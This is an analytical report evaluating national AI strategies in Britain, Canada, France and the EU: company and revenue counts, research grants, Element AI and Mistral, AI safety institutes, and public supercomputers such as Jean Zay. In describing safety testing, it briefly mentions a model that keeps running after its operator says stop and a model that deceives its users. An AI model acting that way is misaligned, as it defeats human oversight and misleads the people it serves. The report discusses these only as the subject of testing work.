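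Doubling in four years is growth of about 19% a year, which is not exceptional. Ipsos MORI's *Impact review of Innovate UK's AI-related activity* (2021) reports that the number of British companies developing AI products and services rose from around 400 in the mid-2010s to over 1,000 in 2020. Worldwide equity investment in AI companies rose from £614 million in 2010 to over £36 billion in 2020. France would very likely have gained many AI start-ups without a strategy, especially since the state committed less than a third of the money it had planned for business in the first phase.

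#### The United Kingdom

The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* (2025), which consultants led by Perspective Economics prepared, separates "dedicated" companies, whose main income is from AI, from "diversified" ones, which sell AI alongside other things:

| Estimated AI revenue (£ billion) | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated companies | 5.2 | 4.5 | 4.9 |
| Diversified companies | 5.4 | 9.7 | 19.0 |
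| Total | 10.6 | 14.2 | 23.9 |

Revenue more than doubled in two years, but revenue at companies that mainly sell AI fell by 6%. Diversified companies accounted for 96% of the growth in 2024.

The consultants estimate a diversified company's AI revenue from the share of its employees who appear, from web data, to work on AI. If a company has 10,000 employees and £1 billion in revenue, and 500 of the employees seem to work on AI, £50 million counts as AI revenue. If 1,000 seem to the following year, £100 million counts, even if customers are buying the same services. They tightened their criteria because so many companies now mention AI in their marketing, but they acknowledge that some of the increase comes from relabeling. In 2024 they added 165 large companies, including the London Stock Exchange Group, partly because of new services and partly because of how the companies describe their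 products.

Companies also drop out of the data, and only 2,116 of the 3,170 listed in 2022 have remained since. Their AI revenue rose from £9.2 billion to £15.4 billion, which accounts for slightly less than half of the total increase. The rest came from companies added later.

Company registrations are even easier to inflate, because registering a name takes far less work than selling an AI product. Ingham (2026), in *3,183 'AI' companies registered in UK in first nine months of 2026*, reports that registrations were up 29% and that 250 existing firms had rebranded. The sector study, which used a different definition, found only about 650 new AI companies in all of 2023.

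The UK government publishes a study of the AI sector every year, partly to help it evaluate its policies, according to its *Artificial Intelligence sector study* page. But the series starts in 2022, with DSIT's *Artificial Intelligence Sector Study* (2023), four years after the AI Sector Deal, so it has no baseline for Britain's first-wave strategy. AI also has no official industry code. The Office for National Statistics' *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account* sets out an approach to compiling the office's own account of AI in the economy, which could eventually provide a steadier definition.

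#### Canada

Canada's 18 spin-offs are a more direct measure because each company is linked to a researcher the strategy paid. That is one company for about every seven of the roughly 130 chairs. A professor could name a company that existed before the chair, and two professors could name the same one. The count also doesn't show how many of the companies survived, or in which country. Leading AI professors were already starting companies before 2017, so 18 is better read as an upper limit on the number of companies the chairs led to than as an estimate. Canada's other company figures cover jobs and come from companies' own reports to the government.

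### Britain's AI grants

Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, pays part of the cost of companies' research projects. Ipsos MORI reviewed £323 million in grants for 757 AI projects from 2005 to 2020. Unlike most company counts, the review used a comparison group.

The evaluators compared companies that won grants early with companies that won them later. If one company won in 2015 and another in 2019, the second shows roughly how the first might have developed until 2019 without the money. The evaluators also compared winners with 667 AI companies that had no grant. They had wanted to compare winners with companies that applied and failed, but they had found the AI projects by searching project summaries and could not search the rejected applications in the same way.

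Comparing companies that won early with those that won late is sensible because both were good enough to win. But 87% of the projects started in 2017 or later, so there were few early winners and little time to observe them.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of each grant |
|---|---|
| Employment | +6.4% to +8.3% |
| Turnover | No significant effect overall |
| Equity investment raised | +5.3% to +16.4% |
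| New AI companies each year in the same local area, outside London | +8.3% |
| New AI companies each year in the same local area, in London | No significant effect |

Ipsos MORI calculated a total of 6,200 to 8,000 jobs by applying the employment effect to 984 awards and an average of 98 employees per company. A few large companies seem to dominate that average. A chart in the same review shows average employment of no more than about 12 at grant-winning companies, probably because it leaves out the largest ones or averages them differently. With 12 employees instead of 98, the same percentages would give about 760 to 980 jobs. The finding that grants helped companies hire is fairly convincing, but the total is not. The total also doesn't account for workers who left other British companies.

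The lack of an effect on turnover isn't surprising, since only about half of the projects had finished and sales figures can reach the official records up to two years late. The evidence on research spending is less useful because the estimated increase ranges from £46 million to £685 million, against £174 million of public money spent. The highest estimate would mean each public pound brought in almost £3 of private research spending, while the lowest would mean public money replaced private money.

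The result for new companies is the closest to a test of whether public money creates firms. The increase of 8.3% per grant amounts to about one more AI company a year in an area outside London. London had 65% of Britain's AI start-ups but received 31% of the grants, and the evaluators suspect that grants there mostly helped some companies compete with others for the same staff.

As with China's pilot zones, the areas that received support may already have been growing faster than the rest, and places with more new companies will also apply for more grants. The evaluators compared only areas that received grants at some point. They allowed for permanent differences between areas and for national trends, but not for differences in earlier growth.

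The grants are also a poor test of the Sector Deal, because most came from competitions open to other technologies and the review excludes projects under the Industrial Strategy Challenge Fund, which was part of the industrial strategy behind the Deal. The review is an interim report from August 2021, and no final version seems to be public.

Selling a company to a foreign buyer can also limit what a grant achieves for the country that paid for it. The review describes four notable sales, worth a total of £832 million, of AI companies that had received grants. The buyers were Roper, Medtronic, L3 and Astellas, none of them British. British founders and investors may have done very well from these sales, and the jobs may have stayed, but future profits go to the new owners.

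### Element AI and Mistral

The best-known AI start-ups of Canada and France show how public support can reach a company without any strategy having created it.

| | Element AI | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Started | Montreal, October 2016 | Paris, April 2023 |
| Public investors | Canada's federal development bank, the Quebec government and Quebec's public pension fund manager | Bpifrance, the French state investment bank |
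| Outcome | Sale to an American company, announced in November 2020, for about $230 million | Independent and valued at €11.7 billion in September 2025 |

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning at the Université de Montréal, started Element AI with several partners five months before the Canadian government announced its strategy, so the strategy can't have caused the company's founding. The company benefited from decades of public funding for Bengio's research. The strategy later paid for Mila, the Montreal institute Bengio led, which trained the kind of people Element AI needed but also competed with it for researchers. Element AI is not known to have depended on public supercomputers.

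Element AI raised about $257 million, including a CAD 200 million round in 2019 in which the Quebec government and the province's pension fund manager took part. A list of Canadian AI start-ups made that year would have counted the company as a great success. Little more than a year after that round, it agreed to be bought by ServiceNow, a Californian software company, for less than its investors had put in. ServiceNow mainly wanted the researchers and the technology. It wound down most of the business with existing customers and made Montreal a base for its own AI research. Canada therefore kept many of the jobs, although a talent record based on employers' headquarters would show them as lost.

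Mistral, which builds large language models, was founded five years after the French strategy began, so the strategy could have helped it more. But the strategy contributed little to its founders' training. Arthur Mensch completed a doctorate at Inria in 2018, the year the strategy began. Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix earned French doctorates while working at Facebook's Paris laboratory, which opened in 2015. All three learned to build large models at American-owned companies. The strategy may have helped there, since France was trying to attract foreign laboratories. DeepMind, which later employed Mensch, announced its Paris office as President Macron launched the strategy.

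Bpifrance invested in Mistral's €105 million first funding round in June 2023, but private investors supplied most of the money. For its first model, released that September, Mistral used both a commercial American cloud provider and Leonardo, a supercomputer in Italy that the EU helped pay for. Without Leonardo, it could probably have rented more commercial capacity at a higher cost. Public support therefore contributed, but its effect is hard to separate from that of private support, and much of the public support was European or predated the strategy.

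Most of Mistral's value is still unrealized. American funds led its early rounds, and ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines, invested €1.3 billion in 2025 for about 11% of the company. If the company succeeds, the gains will go to shareholders in several countries, though France will also have the headquarters, the jobs and the taxes. As long as Bpifrance keeps its shares, the French state will receive part of any profit from a sale, a return it could not expect from a research grant.

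## Records on AI safety capacity

Governments have patchy records on researchers, papers and companies, and hardly any on AI safety. None of the British, Canadian, French or EU evaluations measured whether a country had become better at finding and reducing dangers from AI systems. Few planners in 2017 or 2018 had set that as a goal. An evaluator can still trace when each country set up a safety institute, who paid for it and where its staff had worked before.

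### Ethics, trust and safety

The first strategies mostly promised "ethical" or "trustworthy" AI. These aims overlap with safety, since a diagnostic tool that fails on dark skin raises ethical, trust and safety concerns, but they lead to different work. Ethics covers whether a city should use facial recognition at all, and trust covers whether a hospital has good reason to rely on software that reads its scans. Safety work would include testing whether a model helps someone write malware, or keeps going after its operator tells it to stop.

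Canada's 2017 strategy gave CIFAR the job of leading discussion about AI's economic, ethical, policy and legal implications. The EU's plans aimed to build what the European Court of Auditors calls an ecosystem of "excellence and trust". The American and Chinese commitments were more closely related to AI safety.

Under official definitions, the same project could count as either AI safety or AI ethics. In the glossary to its evaluation, ISED defines AI safety as practices that make AI benefit humanity and minimize harm, and AI ethics as the study of how to increase AI's benefits while reducing its risks.

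Trust is the easiest of the three to measure, because a survey can measure it. Canada's 2026 strategy treats trust as its guiding aim and cites a study that ranked the country 42nd of 47 on trust in AI systems. But advertising could raise trust without making any system safer, and an institute might lower it by publishing serious faults in popular products.

### Canada's nearest indicator

None of the nine outcomes in Canada's logic model concerns safety. The nearest indicator is the number of projects in which the three AI institutes examined AI's effects on society. The target was two a year, and the institutes reported 14 to 25.

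This indicator could both overcount and undercount safety work. A study of how AI affects wages would count, although it has little to do with safety, while a technical method for detecting when a model deceives its users might not. The evaluators also don't report what the projects found or whether anyone used the results.

The evaluators came a little closer to measuring an outcome when they asked the institutes' industry partners which of their AI capabilities had improved. Only 22% named ethics and governance, the lowest share of the five capabilities listed, while 64% named building AI models, the highest. The 22% figure shows where the institutes' effort went, but it is not a failure, because the partners had mostly come for help with products.

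ISED nevertheless concluded that the strategy was advancing AI "ethics, and safety", again based on the opinions of interviewees and survey respondents.

The evaluation did not cover the part of the strategy most relevant to testing, the funding for the Standards Council of Canada, because the council is a state-owned corporation. The council received CAD 8.6 million, about 2% of second-phase funding, partly for a program to check whether AI products meet agreed standards. The evaluators found that CIFAR and the institutes were paying for international work on responsible AI from their own budgets, because the planners of the second phase had not fully foreseen the need.

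The 2026 strategy repeats the pattern. ISED gives numbers for its intended outcomes on jobs, training and business adoption, but none for protecting Canadians from AI risks, the first outcome on its list.

### France and the EU

France did more on trust than Canada in the first phase. In July 2018 a government council chose, as one of two "grand challenges" in AI, the question of how to secure, certify and make reliable the systems that use it. According to the Cour des comptes, the money went to three things:

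- Confiance.ai, a set of software tools for industry, which put more than a hundred components online
- a research platform on the safety of self-driving vehicles
- an effort to bring French companies into the bodies that write AI standards

The auditors found that the challenges lost momentum when their coordinators left, and that tracking of the money and results was patchy. The hundred software components are an output, but nobody seems to have recorded how many companies used them or whether they caught any faults.

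There is indirect evidence that such tools were needed. Sponsors of the state's "AI Challenges" adopted the resulting systems in only one case in ten, which the economy ministry linked to the lack of any rigorous test of the systems' robustness.

In the second phase, France budgeted €221 million for "embedded, frugal and trustworthy" AI. About €140 million of that was for chips and AI that runs on devices such as cars. Officials measure progress on the whole strand by the total money French AI start-ups raise, the same indicator they use for generative AI. ASML's €1.3 billion investment in Mistral would therefore count as progress on trustworthy AI.

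The EU's record has a different gap, because its auditors excluded the AI Act, the EU's main instrument for controlling AI risks. The exclusion was reasonable, since legislators had only just agreed the law when the audit appeared in May 2024, but it meant the auditors judged the plans almost entirely on coordination, money and infrastructure. They credit the EU with early steps to explore AI risks but do not measure what those steps achieved.

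### Three safety institutes

In April 2023 the British government committed an initial £100 million to a taskforce on large AI models, chaired by the technology investor Ian Hogarth. The government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute that November, at the international summit it hosted at Bletchley Park, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The United States announced its own institute at the same summit, where Canada's innovation minister first told The Logic that he was interested in one.

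Canada's April 2024 budget funded an AI safety institute. A month later, world leaders meeting in Seoul agreed to build a network of publicly backed safety institutes, according to CTV News' *Federal government launching research institute for AI safety*. The Canadian institute opened on November 12, 2024, the week before the network first met. Governments were partly copying one another, as they had in 2017 and 2018.

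France announced its institute, Inesia, in January 2025, shortly before it hosted the next summit in Paris. It brings together Inria, the national cybersecurity agency, the national testing laboratory and PEReN, a state unit that analyzes digital platforms. A national security secretariat under the prime minister and a directorate of the economy ministry run it jointly.

| | United Kingdom | Canada | France |
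|---|---|---|---|
| Start | November 2023 | November 2024 | January 2025 (announced) |
| Money | £100 million at first; about £66 million a year by 2025 | CAD 50 million over five years; another CAD 50 million promised in June 2026 | €36 million budgeted; nothing committed by June 30, 2025 |
| Form | New organization inside the technology ministry | Office in the industry ministry, with research run by CIFAR and the National Research Council | Four existing bodies, no new legal entity |
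| Staff | More than 100 technical staff by 2025 | No headcount in the launch announcement | Staff of the four bodies |

In a typical year, the British institute has more than ten times the original budget of the Canadian institute. Canada's CAD 50 million was 2% of a CAD 2.4 billion AI package, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024).

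Inesia was the only program in its part of the French strategy for which the state had committed no money by mid-2025. Its four partners still worked on evaluation with their own budgets. Inria, for example, led the development of a public ranking of language models in French. But the auditors listed Inesia among the initiatives that the state still needed to put into practice.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute funds research and advises on policy but has no regulatory power, according to Research Money's *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*. At its launch, officials had not yet decided which risks it would test for or whether it would try to examine systems before release. Tech Policy Press' *Initial Takeaways from the Canadian AI Safety Institute Launch* raised the question of whether it would focus on the most serious dangers of next-generation models.

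CIFAR's first ten AI safety grants were worth CAD 100,000 each for one year (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*). In February 2026 it added four projects on alignment, or making AI systems do what their developers intend, at CAD 165,000 each, bringing the total to 16 (CIFAR, 2026). Another group of eight CIFAR projects covers subjects such as Indigenous data sovereignty, the certification of AI for professional work, and the effect of persuasive AI on democracy. All of these fit the government's definition of safety. Someone worried mainly about losing control of advanced systems would count far fewer, and the four alignment grants come to CAD 660,000 in their first year.

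### Where the people came from

Canada's safety program draws heavily on organizations involved in its first AI strategy. CIFAR received CAD 27 million of the safety institute's money to run the institute's research program. In December 2024 CIFAR appointed two co-directors, Catherine Régis of Mila and Nicolas Papernot of the Vector Institute. The program's research council has nine other members, from the three AI institutes, the National Research Council and the University of British Columbia. One of them, Elissa Strome, heads the AI strategy.

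Two of the four Canadian researchers with alignment grants, Linglong Kong and Bei Jiang, hold chairs under the strategy, according to Amii (2026). Two of the three leaders Amii lists for its earlier safety projects also hold chairs, and the third is a postdoctoral researcher at the institute.

The most prominent example is Yoshua Bengio, Mila's founder and a chairholder. Bengio oversaw the International AI Safety Report, to which 96 researchers and officials contributed (Hemmadi, 2025). The Canadian program then used that report to choose its first topics.

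This pattern is weaker evidence than it looks. CIFAR runs both the chairs and the safety grants, so it was likely to turn to people it knew. Most of Canada's leading AI professors already belonged to the three institutes, so a new program on AI in farming would have recruited there too. Bengio was also a leading researcher in Montreal long before 2017.

The links between first-wave programs and the safety institute are weaker in Britain. One direct link is Yarin Gal of Oxford, the taskforce's first research director, who held one of the Sector Deal's Turing AI Fellowships. But two of the institute's other senior figures, Geoffrey Irving and Jade Leung, came from Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which the first strategy had set up for these questions, stayed separate from the institute.

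France's institute consists of four bodies that already existed. One of them, Inria, has coordinated the research part of the national strategy since 2019. It had already worked with another, PEReN, on RegalIA, a first-phase pilot project that lent public researchers to the people studying digital platforms. The strategy therefore helped bring two of the partners together, though it founded neither.

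### By-product or new money

According to one account of these institutes, safety capacity was a by-product of general talent funding. Governments paid for AI professors without telling them what to study, and those professors were available when safety became urgent. The best evidence for this comes from Canada's evaluation, in which interviewees said that five years of stable, flexible funding allowed "quick pivots (e.g., AI safety)".

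The sums make this plausible. A chair brought at most about CAD 216,000 a year, against CAD 100,000 for one of the first safety grants. If a chairholder won a grant and moved the whole research group to safety, up to about two-thirds of its funding would come from the older program. Probably few moved the whole group, and the evaluators don't say how many moved at all. Some may also have relabeled existing research as safety, since work on making models robust to errors was common well before 2023.

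The other account is that capacity came from new money after 2023. France is the most useful case. It spent more on AI research than planned in its first phase, so it had plenty of the talent that the by-product account relies on. It had also funded some work on trust, including Confiance.ai and part of a €73 million research program designed in late 2021. Yet by mid-2025 the state had committed nothing to its safety institute. Britain gave its taskforce £100 million at the start and had a working institute within months, hiring partly from companies that no strategy had funded.

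The two accounts are largely compatible. General funding seems to have supplied much of Canada's leadership in safety and some of Britain's. Whether those leaders had a common program, staff and access to the models depended on dedicated money, and a professor with a chair can't make a company hand over a model before its release. The evidence favors new money as the explanation for the institutions and older funding as the explanation for the people in Canada, although nobody has checked what Canadian researchers would have worked on without the older funding.

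When the Canadian government announced its AI safety institute, it cited Canada's second place for top-tier AI researchers. That ranking came from MacroPolo's 2019 data rather than the 2022 edition, which was less favorable to Canada.

An analyst could test the by-product account with public data by recording the share of each researcher's papers that were on safety, for each year from 2017 to 2026, for the 80 people who held chairs in December 2019 and for Canadian AI professors without a chair. If the share rose from 4% to 20% among chairholders and from 4% to 12% among the others, the 8-point difference would be a first estimate of what flexible funding added. Selection would remain a problem, because stronger researchers may also be quicker to change subject. The analyst would also have to decide what counts as a safety paper before looking at the results.

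### Measures that governments could collect

Three figures would say much more than a count of projects:

| Measure | How to count it | Latest figures |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time safety researchers | Add up working time, not names | UK: more than 100 technical staff. Canada: more than 55 experts, working time not given |
| Systems tested | Separate tests before and after release, and record the hours spent | UK: more than 30 models by late 2025. Canada: 11 in one Vector Institute study |
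| Findings acted on | Share of reported faults that the developer fixed and that stayed fixed | Single cases only |

The Canadian figures come from *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026), an account of the program's first year. The 55 experts could represent very different amounts of research time. The first ten grants could each support up to two postdoctoral researchers. If 20 of the experts were full-time postdocs and the other 35 were professors giving a tenth of their time, the program would have the equivalent of 23.5 full-time researchers. If all 55 gave a tenth of their time, it would have 5.5.

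Davidson also reports that CIFAR awarded CAD 2.4 million in 2025, or 9% of its CAD 27 million. An even spread over the institute's five years would be CAD 5.4 million a year. A slow first year is normal, but the gap between awards and an even spread is worth publishing every year, because Germany and France took a long time to spend their first-wave money.

An institute can inflate its count of systems tested by running a short automatic test on dozens of models. The Vector Institute's study assessed the reliability and accuracy of 11 leading models, which is useful to someone choosing one for a hospital but is different work from spending weeks trying to get one unreleased model to help with a cyberattack. Recording the hours spent on each test and the testers' access to the model would distinguish the two kinds of work.

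Of the three measures, the share of findings acted on is the closest to an outcome. Suppose an institute reports 40 faults and the developers say they have fixed 30. If the institute tests again and finds that only 24 of the fixes hold, the true rate is 60%, not 75%. The companies' cooperation matters, and most of the public evidence so far comes from them. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that the British institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. It said some had led to engineering fixes, but not how many fixes it had made. The rate also needs careful interpretation, since an institute could raise it by reporting only faults that are easy to repair.

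Canada has the best opportunity to start recording a baseline for safety, which the first strategies lacked, because it has promised CAD 50 million for its institute to track emerging risks, do technical research and carry out "transparent evaluations of AI models". The government could record the institute's staff, tests and fixes before that money arrives.

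## Public computing: delivery records and how to judge today's programs

Testing an AI model for dangers takes a lot of specialized computing power, and building one takes more. Governments now spend heavily on computing power. Canada's current computing plan is worth CAD 2 billion, 16 times as much as its entire 2017 strategy. The first strategies also paid for computers, on a much smaller scale, and the French and Canadian projects are the best evidence of how well governments deliver them.

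### Jean Zay and BLOOM

France's first strategy produced Jean Zay, a public supercomputer near Paris. CNRS, the national research center, runs it on behalf of GENCI, the state agency that buys such machines. In January 2019, Thiebaut, an executive at the manufacturer HPE, announced a peak speed of 14 petaflop/s (14 million billion calculations per second) in *Powerful Supercomputing to Propel France's High-Performance Computing (HPC) & Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2019). According to the Cour des comptes, Jean Zay opened that year at 16 petaflop/s, well behind the American machines Summit (200) and Sierra (125) and behind Switzerland's Piz Daint (25).

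Extensions in March 2020, November 2020 and June 2022 brought Jean Zay's peak performance to 37 petaflops, but after each one, researchers still asked for more time than the machine could supply. A fourth extension raised its peak to 126 petaflops, about what Sierra offered when Jean Zay opened. That extension cost €45 million, of which the AI strategy paid €40 million, and the operators kept the machine running during the installation.

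That extension shows how quickly a state can deliver once it has signed a contract. GENCI chose the manufacturer, Eviden, in March 2024. Installation took four months, and the first 13 research projects started work in July. But President Macron had announced the extension in June 2023, and it officially opened in May 2025, according to CNRS's *Jean Zay supercomputer*. The project therefore took four, 13 or 23 months, depending on the dates used. The 13 months from announcement to first use are the fairest measure, because they include the procurement but not the wait for the official opening.

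Support staff and electricity were harder to fund than the machine. Engineers at Jean Zay and in four regional centers help users adapt their programs, and the Cour des comptes says this combination of hardware and support inspired the EU's later "AI factories". The strategy set aside €10 million to keep and strengthen the support team but had paid out only €1.3 million by mid-2025, and the delay made it harder to manage the staff. CNRS alone pays for the electricity, which cost an estimated €3.4 million in 2025. At that rate, five years of electricity would cost about €17 million, more than a third of the price of the extension, and none of it appears in the strategy's accounts.

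Inspenet's *France boosts AI with expansion of Jean Zay supercomputer* reports that the number of AI projects on the machine rose from 72 to more than 1,400 by 2024. This is evidence of use, but even if we count the whole fourth extension, capacity rose eightfold while projects rose almost twentyfold, so the average project's share fell by about 60%. The true loss is probably smaller, because the early users may not have filled the machine and newer chips suit AI better than a petaflop count suggests. Still, an operator can raise the number of projects by giving each one less time.

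The best-known result is BLOOM, a large language model that an international group of researchers called BigScience trained on Jean Zay and released in 2022. The auditors call it a scientific success and compare its performance with that of OpenAI's GPT-3, which they describe as its contemporary, although GPT-3 came out two years earlier. Few university groups could have paid commercial prices for a training run of that size, so BLOOM may well not have existed without the public machine.

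BLOOM never became a product. The auditors blame the lack of strong governance that could have brought together a group of companies and enough money. That is plausible but incomplete, because BigScience was a research collaboration whose members had not set out to build a consumer service. OpenAI turned its own models into ChatGPT with further training, a large engineering staff and billions of dollars from Microsoft, whereas France supplied only computer time. The public money worked if BLOOM's purpose was research, but the state funded the wrong step if it wanted a French competitor to ChatGPT.

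### Canada's computing project

The second phase of Canada's strategy gave CAD 40 million to the Digital Research Alliance of Canada, which runs shared computers for researchers, to buy AI systems for three sites. The money covered 2021 to 2026. ISED compared the planned dates with what happened:

| Step | Planned for | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Asking suppliers for information | October–December 2022 | 3 months |
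| Calling for bids | January–March 2023 | 12 to 15 months |
| Choosing the systems | April–June 2023 | 21 months |
| Preparing the data centers | January–March 2023 | 18 to 24 months |
| Deciding who gets computer time | April–June 2023 | 18 months |
| Monitoring and metrics | October–December 2022 | 21 months |

Procurement caused the main delays. Many organizations had a say in the bidding documents, and equipment was scarce because companies everywhere were competing for the same chips in the boom after ChatGPT. Connecting the systems also took longer than planned. Then the partners had to agree on how to share the processors. The three AI institutes wanted access quickly, while the Alliance and the department wanted a process that was fair to researchers across the country. Both positions are reasonable, but the institutes said nobody had told them in advance which approvals they would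 need or how long these would take.

Only the equipment shortage was outside the government's control. The planners could have settled the approvals and sharing rules in 2021 or 2022, while they waited for funding. The chip shortage doesn't explain why a hiring step ran a year late.

The people involved saw the project as a stopgap until something larger arrived. The government announced the larger plan, worth CAD 2 billion, in its April 2024 budget. Under the revised schedule, the Alliance was due to finish choosing its CAD 40 million of machines almost a year later, when only one of the five funded years remained.

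### The cost of 21 months

A late building is usually as useful as it would have been on time. A late AI computer is not, because everyone else's computers have grown. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. If a machine of fixed size arrives *d* months late, its size relative to new capacity shrinks to

$$2^{-d/9}$$

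of what it would have been. A delay of nine months halves it, and a delay of 21 months leaves about a fifth, since 2 to the power 21/9 is about 5.

If a government orders a machine equal to one thousandth of the computing capacity the world installs in a quarter, and it arrives 21 months late, it will equal about one five-thousandth of what the world is then installing each quarter. Canada's case is probably worse than the formula implies, because the first six months of its delay fell in 2023, when new capacity was growing about sixfold a year. If capacity grew at that rate in 2023 and 2.5-fold a year afterward, the machine's share would fall to about an eighth of the original, rather than a fifth.

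This calculation assumes that the machine's size is fixed. A buyer with a fixed budget can order newer chips after a delay and get more computing for the same money, which recovers part of the loss. But researchers still go without the machine for 21 months, and a student who starts a doctorate in 2023 can't postpone the degree. Epoch AI also sees some signs that growth has slowed further, though these may only reflect a lull between generations of chips.

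Delays look worse when public programs are compared with the largest private sites. Epoch AI finds that the record size for an AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so it doubles three times during a 21-month delay. No public program is trying to match those sites, but the gap determines what publicly funded researchers can do, including whether they can retrain a model close to the leading ones to study its faults. Most countries also started from a weak position. About 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, leaving about 18% for all other countries combined, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

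### Today's programs and what they count

**Canada.** For the CAD 2 billion plan, the OECD's *AI Sovereign Compute Infrastructure Program (AI SCIP)* (2026) lists CAD 705 million for a public supercomputer, up to CAD 700 million for private data centers and CAD 200 million to expand existing public systems. *Canadian sovereign AI*, a researcher's notes on the plan, also lists CAD 300 million to subsidize access through existing providers and up to CAD 240 million for the AI company Cohere. The supercomputer's budget has since grown to as much as about CAD 890 million over seven fiscal years from 2026–27, according to ISED's *Program guide*. BetaKit's *Canada opens applications to build a public AI supercomputer* now puts the whole plan at CAD 2.4 billion.

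Applications to build the supercomputer closed on June 1, 2026, according to ISED's *AI Sovereign Compute Infrastructure Program*. That was 26 months after the budget that announced the machine. Applicants had to show they could provide "significant service delivery" within 18 months of selection. The government aims to finish the machine in 2031, according to New Space Economy.

**The United Kingdom.** DSIT has committed £2 billion to expand public computing twentyfold by 2030. Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol, opened in July 2025. Researchers, businesses and start-ups can use the public machines for free. The government also planned to expand capacity at Cambridge sixfold by spring 2026, and it has put £750 million toward a national supercomputer in Edinburgh. DSIT's figures for public computing capacity are 2 exaflops (thousands of petaflops) in 2024 and 21 in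 2025, with a target of 420 in 2030.

The European Union's AI factories are centers that offer companies and researchers time on EU-backed supercomputers, along with training and technical help. EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing body, chooses them by competition and picked a French consortium in March 2025. Much larger "gigafactories" are due to follow.

**France.** A new supercomputer called Alice Recoque carries over into the third phase of the strategy, which began in February 2025. It is meant to reach an exaflop, and the French auditors expected its builders to finish by the end of 2026. Part of the money comes from EuroHPC and part from a separate French strategy for cloud computing, so once again only part of the result can be credited to the AI strategy.

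In January 2024 the U.S. National Science Foundation, a federal research funder, began a pilot of the National AI Research Resource. Federal agencies and companies contribute computer time, data and models, and researchers apply to use them.

| Program | Most visible indicator | What the indicator measures |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Service within 18 months of selection; supercomputer by 2031 | Delivery |
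| United Kingdom | 420 exaflops by 2030 | Capacity |
| EU AI factories | Sites selected | Delivery |
| France | An exaflop machine by the end of 2026 | Delivery and capacity |
| United States | Projects supported | Use |

None of these shows whether the computers produced anything. Kyle Macmillan makes this complaint about Canada's plan in *Canada's Sovereign AI Compute Strategy*, arguing that it sets no measurable criteria for success. He slightly overstates the problem, because the 18-month condition is measurable, and it is sensible given the record of the CAD 40 million project. But a supercomputer could meet that condition while half its capacity went unused.

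Capacity figures are also hard to compare because they use different units. CNRS counts 64-bit calculations, the precise kind that weather models need, while "AI" exaflops normally count much less precise ones, which the same chip performs far faster. This difference explains most of the 167-fold gap between Britain's 21 exaflops and the figure for Jean Zay. Governments would need to agree on one unit, such as the equivalent number of a single standard chip, before anyone could rank their programs.

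The British target looks less ambitious next to worldwide growth. Reaching 420 exaflops from 21 in five years requires growth of about 82% a year, while new capacity worldwide has been growing 150% a year. If that pace lasted until 2030, which is far from certain, Britain could reach its target and still have a smaller share of the world's AI computing than it has now.

### Capacity, hours and results

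An evaluator should keep three quantities separate:

| Level | What to record | Jean Zay's record |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity installed | Speed in a standard unit, and the date the first users started | 126 petaflop/s; July 2024 |
| Hours used | Hours that projects ran, by field and type of user | More than 1,400 AI projects; demand over five times supply |
| Additional results | Models, findings and products that would not otherwise exist | BLOOM, probably; nobody has counted the rest |

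Oversubscription, meaning demand above what is available, shows that people want a machine but not how much they need it, though officials often treat it as evidence of success. Requests for Jean Zay's fourth extension are more than five times the supply, but time is free for researchers who publish openly, and applicants who expect a cut have a reason to ask for more than they need.

If a supercomputer has 40 units of time and 100 research groups each need one unit, true demand is 2.5 times supply. But if every group expects to receive half of what it requests and therefore asks for two units, the operator reports demand at five times supply. Logs of the hours that projects ran avoid this problem, and any supercomputer operator already keeps them for scheduling.

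Computing hours are also a flawed measure, because inefficient code uses more of them than efficient code. The engineers who help Jean Zay's users write faster code reduce the hours each project needs, so a public computing program judged only on hours would have a reason to get rid of these engineers.

Results are the hardest to count, and hosts tend to choose which ones to publicize. For Isambard-AI's first anniversary, the University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs* described engineering work for clean energy, aerospace and defense. The work may be excellent, but some of those teams would have found another computer without Isambard-AI, and a list of successes doesn't show how many.

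### Comparing applicants on either side of a cutoff

When a program has more applicants than it can accept, evaluators can assess it much better because they can use the rejected applicants to see what happens without the award.

Reviewers score each application out of 100, and the program funds everyone at or above a cutoff, say 70. Comparing all the winners with all the losers would overstate the program's effect, because an applicant who scores 95 is probably much stronger than one who scores 45. But applicants who score 71 and 69 are barely different, and a reviewer's mood could have reversed their order. If applicants just above the cutoff do much better over the next three years than those just below it, the computer time is the likely reason. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

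Even near the cutoff, winners score slightly higher, and the analysis has to allow for that. The simplest version is

$$Y_i = \alpha + \tau D_i + \beta (s_i - c) + \varepsilon_i$$

*Y* is 1 if applicant *i* succeeded and 0 otherwise, *D* is 1 if the applicant won an award, *s* is the score and *c* is the cutoff. τ is the effect of the award, β is how much one more point of score raises the chance of success with or without an award, and ε is the variation the other terms don't explain. Success needs to be defined before the first award, for example as producing a model, dataset or method that at least five outside groups use within three years.

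All the numbers in this example are invented. A program makes 100 awards of €500,000 each to applicants who scored 72 on average. A comparison group of 100 rejected applicants scored 68 on average. Sixty winners and 41 rejected applicants succeed. Across both groups, each extra point goes with one more success per hundred applicants. Because the winners scored four points higher on average, about 45 of them would have succeeded without the award.

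| Invented program | |
|---|---|
| Cost of 100 awards | €50 million |
| Successes among the winners | 60 |
| Successes expected without the awards | 45 |
| Additional successes | 15 |
| Cost per success | €0.8 million |
| Cost per additional success | €3.3 million |

As with the research chairs, the ministry could truthfully announce the lower cost, but it should base the next budget on the higher one. Whether €3.3 million is good value depends on what the successes are worth, and a single widely used medical model might justify the whole program.

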